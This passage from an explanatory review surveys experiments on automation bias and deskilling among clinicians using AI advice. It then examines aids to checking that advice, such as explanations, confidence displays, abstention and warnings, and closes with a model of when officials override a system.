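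The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their results with right suggestions and with wrong ones. Right suggestions presumably helped, so the drop overstates the harm done by wrong ones. The figures don't show how well the same radiologists would have read the same mammograms without suggestions.

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians could choose whether to consult recommendations while diagnosing. Half had access to unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

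Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower. Physicians given the flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

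The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. It also had no group without AI advice, so the 14 points again mix the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of breast screening in which ten readers from the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, they typically caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI on. These misses were omission errors like those in the flight task, except that the readers had nothing more accurate than the image to check. The study was small and deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

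Users can keep accepting wrong advice even when they learn of each mistake immediately. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases each, with an AI recommendation for every case. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then learned whether it was correct. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The first figure may be too low, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

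Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted them half the time. This pilot study is better evidence of how people judge a recommendation than of how physicians diagnose, since most participants were nurses from a paid online panel and nobody verified their credentials.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, a much lower rate than in most of the experiments. A tenth of all cases ended in unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

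### Doctors who ignored good advice

Other experiments have found people relying on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, saw the system's rating, and could then revise their own. They knew that the system was about 80% accurate. The researchers had set it to be wrong on five randomly chosen images.

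| First answer and advice | Number of cases | Cases in which the advice changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, system right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, system wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had copied the system every time, they would have been right on 79% of the images. Their main mistake was therefore relying on the system too little, the opposite of what Dratsch's radiologists did.

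The timing of the advice probably explains part of the contrast. Küper's dermatologists had already committed to an answer when they saw it, and people tend to hold on to a first judgement, as clinicians reading MRI scans did in the analysis by Campagner and colleagues. The scoring may also have hidden some of the advice's influence. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist could move a long way towards correct advice and still be marked wrong.

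These dermatologists were sceptical, but their accuracy still fell by 7 points on images where the system's advice was wrong, and rose by 3 where it was right.

Other studies also suggest that people distinguish to some extent between good and bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid recommended whether to steer left or right, and participants complied 75% of the time when it was right and still 57% when it was wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the much higher ones from the mammogram experiment, because clinicians can only give up a correct decision after making one, while the radiologists' failures include cases that they might have got wrong anyway.

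### What planted errors do to the estimates

Planting errors in the AI's advice lets researchers know which advice is wrong and gives them enough wrong advice to study. It also makes the system much worse than one a hospital would buy. The advice was wrong in 21% of cases in Küper's study of dermatologists, 30% in Dratsch's study of radiologists and 52% in Choudhury's study of nurses and physicians.

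The error rate can decide whether a system looks helpful or harmful. If accuracy rises by $g$ points when the system is right and falls by $h$ points when it is wrong, and the system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, then

$$\text{average change in accuracy} = (1-e)\,g - e\,h$$

For the dermatologists, $g$ is about 3.1 and $h$ about 7.1. At the study's error rate of 21%, the system added 1.0 point. It would add 2.6 points if it were wrong only 5% of the time, and it would do more harm than good if it were wrong more than about 31% of the time.

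This calculation assumes that people react to a wrong answer in the same way however rare wrong answers are, which is doubtful. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case has reason to become wary, but a radiologist whose software is wrong once in a hundred cases gets very little warning and may have stopped checking its answers by the time it makes a mistake. The experiments therefore overestimate how often doctors will get wrong advice in practice, but may underestimate how likely they are to follow it.

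Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. Küper and colleagues chose which images to get wrong without regard to difficulty. Real software probably makes more of its mistakes on hard cases, where the doctor is also unsure and less able to catch them.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoided this problem by using a real system that made its own mistakes. It had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. The 94 radiographers and students who took part generally became more accurate with its help, except on examinations it got wrong and, for students, on those that showed an abnormality. Participants also trusted the system less by the end. But each saw only three examinations, so the study shows little about how people adapt to a poor system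 over time.

Participants in a simulation may try less hard than they would at work, because no patient can be harmed and no colleague reads the same scan. Or they may try harder, because they know researchers are watching and they have only a few cases to review.

### Harm and gain together

Trials of real systems at their natural error rates give a better idea of the balance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting errors from almost 13 to fewer than four per 100 readings. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than two per 100 readings, to automation bias.

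The largest trial included 105,934 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method in which two people read every scan, and it cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, some of which the readers would have missed earlier, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Some readers may well have overlooked a cancer because the AI failed to flag it, but if so, the extra cancers that AI helped them find made up for it. The trial tested one system in one country, and nobody yet knows its effect on deaths.

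A language model's diagnosis is harder to check than a spot that software has marked on a mammogram, which the reader can look at. The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review found no clear benefit from AI. Fifty physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. At least on these written cases, the physicians lost accuracy by not using good advice. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when users can easily check its output, but calls this a hypothesis. If it is right, neither the gains in breast screening nor the error rates in the mammogram experiment carry over easily to the sepsis dose.

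### Skill after long use

Few of these experiments lasted more than a few hours. People who work with a system for years may also lose the ability to work without it. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this effect, in which automation meant to make up for human weakness can weaken people further. A pilot who relies on automation gets less practice flying by hand but still has to take over when it fails, which is likely to be when flying is hardest.

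*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After a faulty airspeed reading, the automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. The accident report listed the pilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as one of the causes. The pilots may never have had this skill, which is slightly different from losing it. Airline guidelines now recommend regular practice in manual flying.

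The most direct evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

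The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend over those months could also explain the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The endoscopists may have become less watchful without the prompts, in which case a few weeks without AI might restore their performance. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI.

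In two randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 points in examinations where doctors used it. If these gains and the 6-point loss were all real and applied to the same clinic, the clinic would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies, but patients examined without AI would still be worse off than before.

People can also pick up a system's mistakes and keep making them without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants did a classification task with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of item. When the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it kept misclassifying those items and didn't improve over the unaided trials. The bias also spread to ambiguous items. The paper suggests that participants had learned a new rule from the biased advice. Someone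 who has learned a system's error in this way is badly placed to notice when the system repeats it.

This is the problem of correlated errors from the infection example, except that here the system causes the correlation. But the experiment was short, and it is unclear whether years of professional training would protect people.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, in which a clinician loses an ability, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never acquires it. A student who always asks a language model for possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to tell heart problems from lung problems. The paper cites studies in which heavy users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, but these are correlations, and weaker students may use AI more.

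Never-skilling would matter even if the software were nearly always right. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and they had presumably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. If future radiologists learn with it from the start, ten years of work may not give them the same protection. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* also raises the possibility that they won't notice which skills they lack. To find out, a hospital has to test people without the software from time to time, because their performance with it doesn't show how well they would do alone.

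### How unchecked use might spread

Staff also see what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) used a computer simulation to explore how this might affect checking. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated people could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer, which took extra effort. Those who verified learned how good the answer was, while those who accepted it unchecked formed a vaguer and more favourable impression.

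Biswas then connected the simulated people in networks. When they learned only from one another's results, their levels of trust became more alike, but overreliance did not rise on average. When Biswas added social proof, which made accepting answers unchecked more attractive to people who saw others doing it, the model's overreliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The score counts unchecked use of wrong answers in full and of partly right answers at half.

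A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be the share of people who use the AI unchecked. The group is in balance when

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(su-c)}}$$

where $s$ is the strength of social proof, $c$ is the advantage of being careful, and $\theta$ is how consistently people choose the option that looks better to them. If $\theta s$ is greater than 4 and $c$ lies within a certain range, the group can settle at either of two levels.

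When $\theta = 10$, $s = 0.5$ and $c = 0.25$, a group that starts with little unchecked use will settle with about one person in seven accepting answers unchecked. The same group will settle at about six in seven if it starts with a lot. The people, the AI and the effort of checking are the same in both cases.

In the full simulation, overreliance rose smoothly rather than jumping between two levels, because the simulated people differed in skill and trust and kept learning. Checking increased again when it was made visible to others or when the effect of social proof was weakened.

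Biswas presents the model as a theoretical tool, not a forecast, and it contains no workplace data. Its central result depends heavily on the built-in assumption that seeing others skip the check makes skipping it more attractive. That is plausible, but colleagues could also encourage checking, for example if a nurse tells the whole ward about a dose that the software got badly wrong.

A hospital could test the assumption if its records show whether a doctor opened the blood results before accepting a recommended dose. If new doctors check equally often at first, but those on wards where colleagues rarely check gradually do so less, that would be some evidence for social proof, provided the wards are equally busy and use the same software.

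## Explanations and other aids to checking

Doctors would probably check more recommendations if each check took less time. Designers have often displayed the reasons behind a recommendation, hoping that users would accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. In most experiments this hasn't worked. Fok and Weld proposed in 2023 that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Many explanations describe how a system reached its answer, which usually gives the user nothing to check.

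### The maze and the risk score

Fok and Weld imagine a program that answers yes or no when asked whether a maze has a valid path through it. Users who see only the answer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the program also draws a path, they can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Checking a path is much faster than finding one, as with the printed colouring of a graph described earlier.

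Such a program can be useful even if it is less accurate than its users. Suppose it draws a valid path through 60 of 100 solvable mazes, and a person working alone would solve 70. The person can accept the 60 valid paths and work on the other 40. If those 40 are no harder for the person than the rest, the person should solve 28 of them, which makes 88 altogether.

The check can show that a path is valid, but not that no valid path exists. If the line crosses a wall, the user still has to search for another path. The check can also become inadequate if the question changes slightly. If the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit isn't enough, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Users could then compare the lengths, although they would have to trust that each path was the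 shortest.

By contrast, a reoffending score might come with a list of the features that influenced it most, such as the defendant's age and number of earlier arrests. A judge can confirm that the list matches the file. But one defendant may reoffend and another with the same list may not, as with the two identical loan applications discussed earlier. If the list fits the judge's hunch, the judge may become more confident without good reason. If it doesn't, Fok and Weld think people often find it easier to explain the difference away.

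A list of features can still expose a gross error. If software diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why checking the list seldom helps. Systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the list looks fine. A system can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who rejects its answer because of that reason loses a correct answer.

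Verifiability is a matter of degree, and a path drawn nine-tenths of the way to the exit would still save work. Projections about people or the future fall near the other end of the range. Fok and Weld borrow an idea from research on how groups agree, in which a solution is "demonstrable" if four conditions hold:

1. The group shares a language or a mathematical system.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem.
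3. Members who can't find the solution can recognise it.
4. The member who has found it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A maths puzzle can meet all four conditions, but a reoffending score fails the second. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on chance and on events that aren't in any file, and better graphics won't supply that information.

### How well the theory fits the experiments

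Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from 25 papers by whether the explanation let the person verify the system's answer and whether the two together did better than either alone (complementary performance).

| | Better together, with the explanation contributing | Better together, but also with only a recommendation and a confidence score | Not better together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 tasks | 0 | 0 |
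| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 tasks | 21 tasks |

The five successes were a maze task and four question-answering tasks, including trivia. The 21 failures include studies of predicting income, stock prices and reoffending, and the study of sepsis dose advice in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*.

The split is suspiciously clean, given that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Some of the classifications were matters of judgement, such as counting a written rationale as verifiable in a trivia quiz but not in a logic test. Classifying the explanations before running the experiments would make for a stronger test.

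The three tasks in the middle column also limit how far the theory applies. In those tasks, people did better with a system's help even though they could not verify its answers. The theory concerns what explanations add, but a confidence score can help in another way, by showing users which answers to doubt.

**Evidence in place of explanations.** In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave each of 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Participants saw how certain the system was and could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third got neither. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

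Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those who had a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. This fits the theory and suggests that an explanation can take the place of a check. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, since people may find a source useful without making better decisions.

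Easy access to the documents probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants opened any of the linked outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own pilot sessions, where the documents were a click away and there was no time limit, some participants read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People may not need the AI's verdict when the evidence is conclusive and they have time to read it, but a doctor choosing a sepsis dose has no document that would settle the question.

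**Transparency and car prices.** In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half of them saw how much each feature of the car had influenced software's answer to the same question. The software was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with its input to make it wrong half the time. Nobody learned the true prices during the task.

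On average, participants dropped a wrong answer for the software's right one 0.6 times, and a right answer for its wrong one 1.0 times. Matschak and colleagues then modelled how these switches related to how transparent people found the software:

| Link between perceived transparency and switching to a wrong answer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the software's competence | +0.211 |
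| Through a stronger sense that the software was responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the software transparent were better at resisting wrong advice in one respect, but they also trusted the software more and felt less responsible, which outweighed the benefit. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency raises reliance more readily than it promotes correction. But their totals suggest that transparency simply went with more reliance on both right and wrong advice, since the total for switching to a right answer was 0.174, almost the same as for switching to a wrong one.

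The causal claim is also shaky, because the researchers randomised the explanations and not how transparent the software seemed to participants. Receiving explanations correlated at 0.04 with good switches and 0.11 with bad ones, neither distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200. Participants rated the software after the task, so some may have called it transparent because they had already followed it.

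### Reasons that do not match the process

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the system produced its output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A drawn path is just as easy to check even if the program's account of how it found the path is wrong. A printout of every weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful, but no judge could use it. They accept that faithful explanations may help users learn a system's abilities over time.

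A language model's explanation can easily differ from how the model reached its answer, and the mismatch is hard to notice because the model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. To produce explanations of a model's uncertainty, Warren and colleagues first identified the passages that affected its certainty, then instructed it to describe how they did so. Some of the explanations left out the passages or the certainty figure, and the researchers had to add them by hand.

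Such mismatches can mislead users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false information from AI advisers. In one study it describes, researchers matched a language model's explanations to its internal confidence, and the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy narrowed. The original explanations had apparently been a poor guide to how far users should trust the answers.

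When an output can't be checked, this is a reason to care more about faithfulness than Fok and Weld do. A user who can verify a path doesn't need to know the program's confidence, but a doctor who can't verify a dose may have little else to go on. An explanation that overstates the model's confidence could then do real harm.

### Whether people and systems do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on complementary performance. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. It often fell short in decision-making but showed promise in creative work (MIT Sloan, 2024). Explanations made no significant difference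 to joint performance, as Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

A person and a system together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even when the system's help does no harm. The dermatologists in Küper's study did slightly better with a system's help but still far worse than the system alone, so the combination failed by that standard.

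People who are more accurate than a system are probably also better at spotting its mistakes, which would explain why they gain more from it. If so, complementary performance will get harder to achieve as systems improve, unless users know something that the system doesn't. The average also covers many different tasks and designs, and a meta-analysis published in 2024 can't show how people work with the systems of 2026.

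### Better judgement or only more caution

Designers have tried many aids besides explanations. A useful aid makes people better at telling good advice from bad. If people reject more bad advice when they use an aid, that alone does not show it is useful, because they may be rejecting more good advice too.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids in an experiment with 400 online workers. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

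A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. The last group saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

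| Aid | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three aids reduced reliance on bad advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also reducing reliance on good advice. It was also the only aid that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04).

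Whether the other aids would help depends on how often the advice is bad. Highlighting stopped people from following 18 in every 100 pieces of bad advice, but also 14 in every 100 pieces of good advice. If these figures are right, highlighting does more good than harm only when at least 44% of the advice that contradicts the user is bad. For the implied answer, the threshold is about 30%. An aid that mainly makes people cautious can therefore seem useful in an experiment with many planted errors but do harm in a hospital whose software is usually right. The thresholds are rough because the reductions in following good advice were not statistically significant.

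The disclaimer's success may not last either. The median session lasted under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer. They tested the ratio 12 times across both tasks and several definitions of reliance, and the disclaimer's improvement was the only significant one. None of the aids significantly improved the ratio for the bean estimates.

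Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had correctly decided whether to follow it. A doctor's growing confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an aid is working.

### Judging first, pausing and comparing options

People who must commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice can't simply adopt that advice. Researchers call this and similar methods cognitive forcing, because they make users think before they can rely on the output. Bo and colleagues suspect that experiments find artificially high overreliance when they show the question and advice together.

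Everyone in their experiment judged first, however, and people without any further aid still followed 56% of the bad advice. The participants who priced cars could also compare the software's answer with their own, but they switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Küper's dermatologists instead held on to their first answers even when the system was right. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice straight away, so they can't isolate the effect of judging first. Judging first may do little more than lower reliance, though a hospital could also use recorded first answers to estimate how far its doctors' errors overlap with the software's.

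**Forced pauses.** A delay before the advice appears, or before a user can accept it, is meant to interrupt habit. Bo and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that short waits can change behaviour, but their own timings give little reason to think that extra time alone is enough. The disclaimer added the least time and worked best. The implied answer took people much longer, and in the bean task it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first answer.

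In that task, the implied answer mostly made people give up on the advice. People who had to do a sum to find out what the model recommended often didn't bother. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, reliance fell from 91% to 67% for good advice and from 85% to 57% for bad advice.

These participants chose how long to spend, so a forced wait might work differently. But a pause can help only if the user has something to check. A doctor might use 30 seconds to find a recent blood result, but just staring at the recommended dose would only delay treatment.

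**Arguments for several options.** A system can also present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, which researchers call evaluative AI. This keeps the user involved in the decision and may stop them from settling on the first answer they see. Fok and Weld discuss it as a possible remedy. Their example of a maze with three exits shows why it might work, since a user can compare three paths but learns little from seeing only one.

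The comparison is less useful if the user can't verify any of the arguments. Suppose a screen sets out a case for more fluid and a case for more vasopressor. The doctor may notice that the case for fluid leaves out the patient's leaking valve, which would help in telling the better recommendation from the worse. But if both cases rest on outcomes estimated from the same hospital records, the doctor has to weigh two projections that can't be checked, and has less time to do it.

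### Confidence displays

Confidence displays can help even when nobody can verify the answer. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and is 99% sure of its answer in 80 of them and 54% sure in the other 20. If these figures are well calibrated, a doctor who is right 70% of the time should accept the first 80 answers and decide the other 20 alone. Together they would be expected to get 79.2 + 14 = 93.2 answers right, more than either would alone.

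This depends on the doctor still being right 70% of the time in the cases where the system is unsure. If those cases are hard for everyone and the doctor's accuracy drops to 50%, the total falls to 89.2, slightly worse than the system alone.

It also depends on displaying the right kind of confidence. In the highlighting experiment, words turned red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink below about 61%. These figures measure how likely the model was to choose a particular word. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" when either would express the same answer, or give a high probability to a wrong number. Participants knew only that the colours meant uncertainty, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. Bo and colleagues found that participants relied on the advice less but did not clearly get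 better at telling good advice from bad.

The most promising trial used a confidence display designed for each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors.

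One group saw only the recommendations. The other also got a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. The nudge had two parts. The physicians first read how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which gave them a general expectation of its accuracy. For each case, they then saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour (red, amber or green), based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

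Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each.

The overall score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it can't establish that the physicians got better at telling them apart. Because half the cases contained errors, a general loss of trust in the recommendations might also have raised the average. It is still plausible that the physicians got better at spotting errors, because the light differed between cases and so could help them decide which recommendations to check more closely. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear how much the benchmark figure contributed.

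The traffic light is a machine projection that the physician can't easily check. The light will help if the rating models make different mistakes from the model they rate. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than real ones. If all four models share a blind spot, the light could turn green on a wrong answer, and a physician would have been safer without it.

### Abstention

A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. In the example with 100 cases, it would answer 80 and leave 20 to the doctor. The expected total is again 93.2, and the doctor no longer has to interpret a confidence figure. Because the software decides which cases to leave to the doctor, the result depends on how well it identifies the ones it is likely to get wrong.

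People may also respond differently to a system that sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group got advice on every decision. The other got advice on only some, and knew that the system advised selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions went without advice and kept the advice equally good in both groups, so any difference came from the experience of selective advice. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

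Selective advice made people who considered themselves financially expert more willing to accept the advice they got, but tended to make those who felt less expert less willing. Wolczynski and colleagues think the confident participants found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's judgement with their own, and that the times without advice gave them a rest. When the AI advised every time, these participants accepted less and less of its advice as the experiment went on. Selective advice slowed that decline.

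The advice in this experiment was always sound, so participants were right to accept more of it. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the confident participants became more accurate, but greater compliance alone would also have improved their accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that abstention can reduce underreliance among people who think they know the subject, but it doesn't test whether they would still catch bad advice.

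If a hospital's software usually makes no recommendation when its confidence is low, doctors may reasonably treat the recommendations it does make as more reliable. They would then be less prepared for cases in which it makes a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

### Reminders of fallibility

The easiest aid to provide is a reminder that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI that consistently made one type of error, then 25 without it. The researchers could then see whether participants kept making the AI's mistakes without its help, as people had in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

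| Experiment | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told the AI was "20% wrong" (64 people), told it was "80% correct" (52), told nothing (59) | Emphasising errors reduced both the following of wrong advice and the mistakes people carried over |
| 2 | General warning about AI errors and biases (100), no warning (98) | The warning reduced the mistakes people carried over |
| 3 | AI with a warning (81), AI without one (84), a warning but no AI (78) | The warning gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than those without it |

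The two descriptions in the first experiment contain the same information, so the difference must come from the emphasis. In the third experiment, even people who had been warned would have done better without this AI. The participants could easily see the right answer for themselves, which makes their remaining errors more striking.

Other tests of general warnings have been less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues judge that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they review. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific pieces of false information from AI.

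Fok and Weld's theory offers one way to reconcile these results. A warning gives people a reason to check, which can help if checking is possible. Participants could look again at the cells in a tissue sample or reread a logic question, but a medical student who doubts a diagnosis may have no quick way to settle it. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

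A warning can also be more specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read about where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and relying on it appropriately in three kinds of task. A hospital could use its own test results in the same way, for example by telling doctors that the sepsis software had performed badly on patients with leaking heart valves. The doctors still couldn't verify a dose, but they would know which patients to call a colleague about before giving it.

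## Overriding the system and speaking against it

A doctor who suspects that a recommended dose is wrong still has to act on that suspicion. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment with tissue samples, 82% of participants who had not been warned about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some. Yet the unwarned group repeated more of the AI's mistakes when they later worked without it than the warned group did.

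To doubt the system privately, the doctor needs a first opinion or some information that didn't come from it, and enough time to compare that with the system's projection.

Overriding the system also requires authority and a willingness to take the blame if the override goes wrong. A nurse who thinks a dose is too high may have no power to change it.

Open dissent means telling colleagues or managers that a recommendation or the system itself is wrong. The nurse can do this without authority over the dose, but someone with that authority must be willing to listen, and the nurse needs protection from punishment for speaking up.

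People often override a system without speaking against it. A doctor who quietly corrects every bad dose the system recommends protects her own patients, but the doctors on the next shift get the same bad recommendations. An official can also object to a recommendation in a meeting and then follow it.

### The blame threshold

In the antibiotics example, the right decision depended on how likely the system was to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do. Officials may also think about which mistake would get them into trouble.

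Let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong, as the official sees it. A wrong override costs the official $b_o$ in blame, and a wrong acceptance costs $b_f$. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will override when $p\,b_f$ is greater than $(1-p)\,b_o$, which means when

$$p > \frac{b_o}{b_o + b_f}$$

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly accepting its projection are equally harmful, the threshold for overriding is a 50% chance that the projection is wrong. If wrongly overriding is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%.

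In the antibiotics example, the system had a 21% chance of being wrong. A doctor who thinks only of the patient overrides it when that chance is above 17%, and so gives the drugs. A doctor who expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it withholds them. Even the shaking chills, which raised the chance of infection to 56%, would not change this doctor's mind. To do that, a new fact would have to favour infection by more than 15 to 1.

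Most doctors care about both the patient and themselves, so their thresholds probably lie somewhere between 17% and 80%. Employers and the law influence where in that range they fall, because they help determine the consequences of each mistake.

Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. A bad release can come to light, but a needless detention can't, because no one sees what the detained person would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a strong reason to override recommendations to release, but little reason to override those to detain.

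A release recommendation can still help defendants if it reduces the blame the judge would face. Suppose a judge would suffer 10 units of blame for a release that goes wrong and 2 for a needless detention, perhaps through complaints about crowded jails. The judge will then detain anyone whose risk is above 2/12, or 17%. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad release, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%. Defendants with risks between 17% and 29% are then released, although their estimated risk hasn't changed.

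### Bail recommendations and elections

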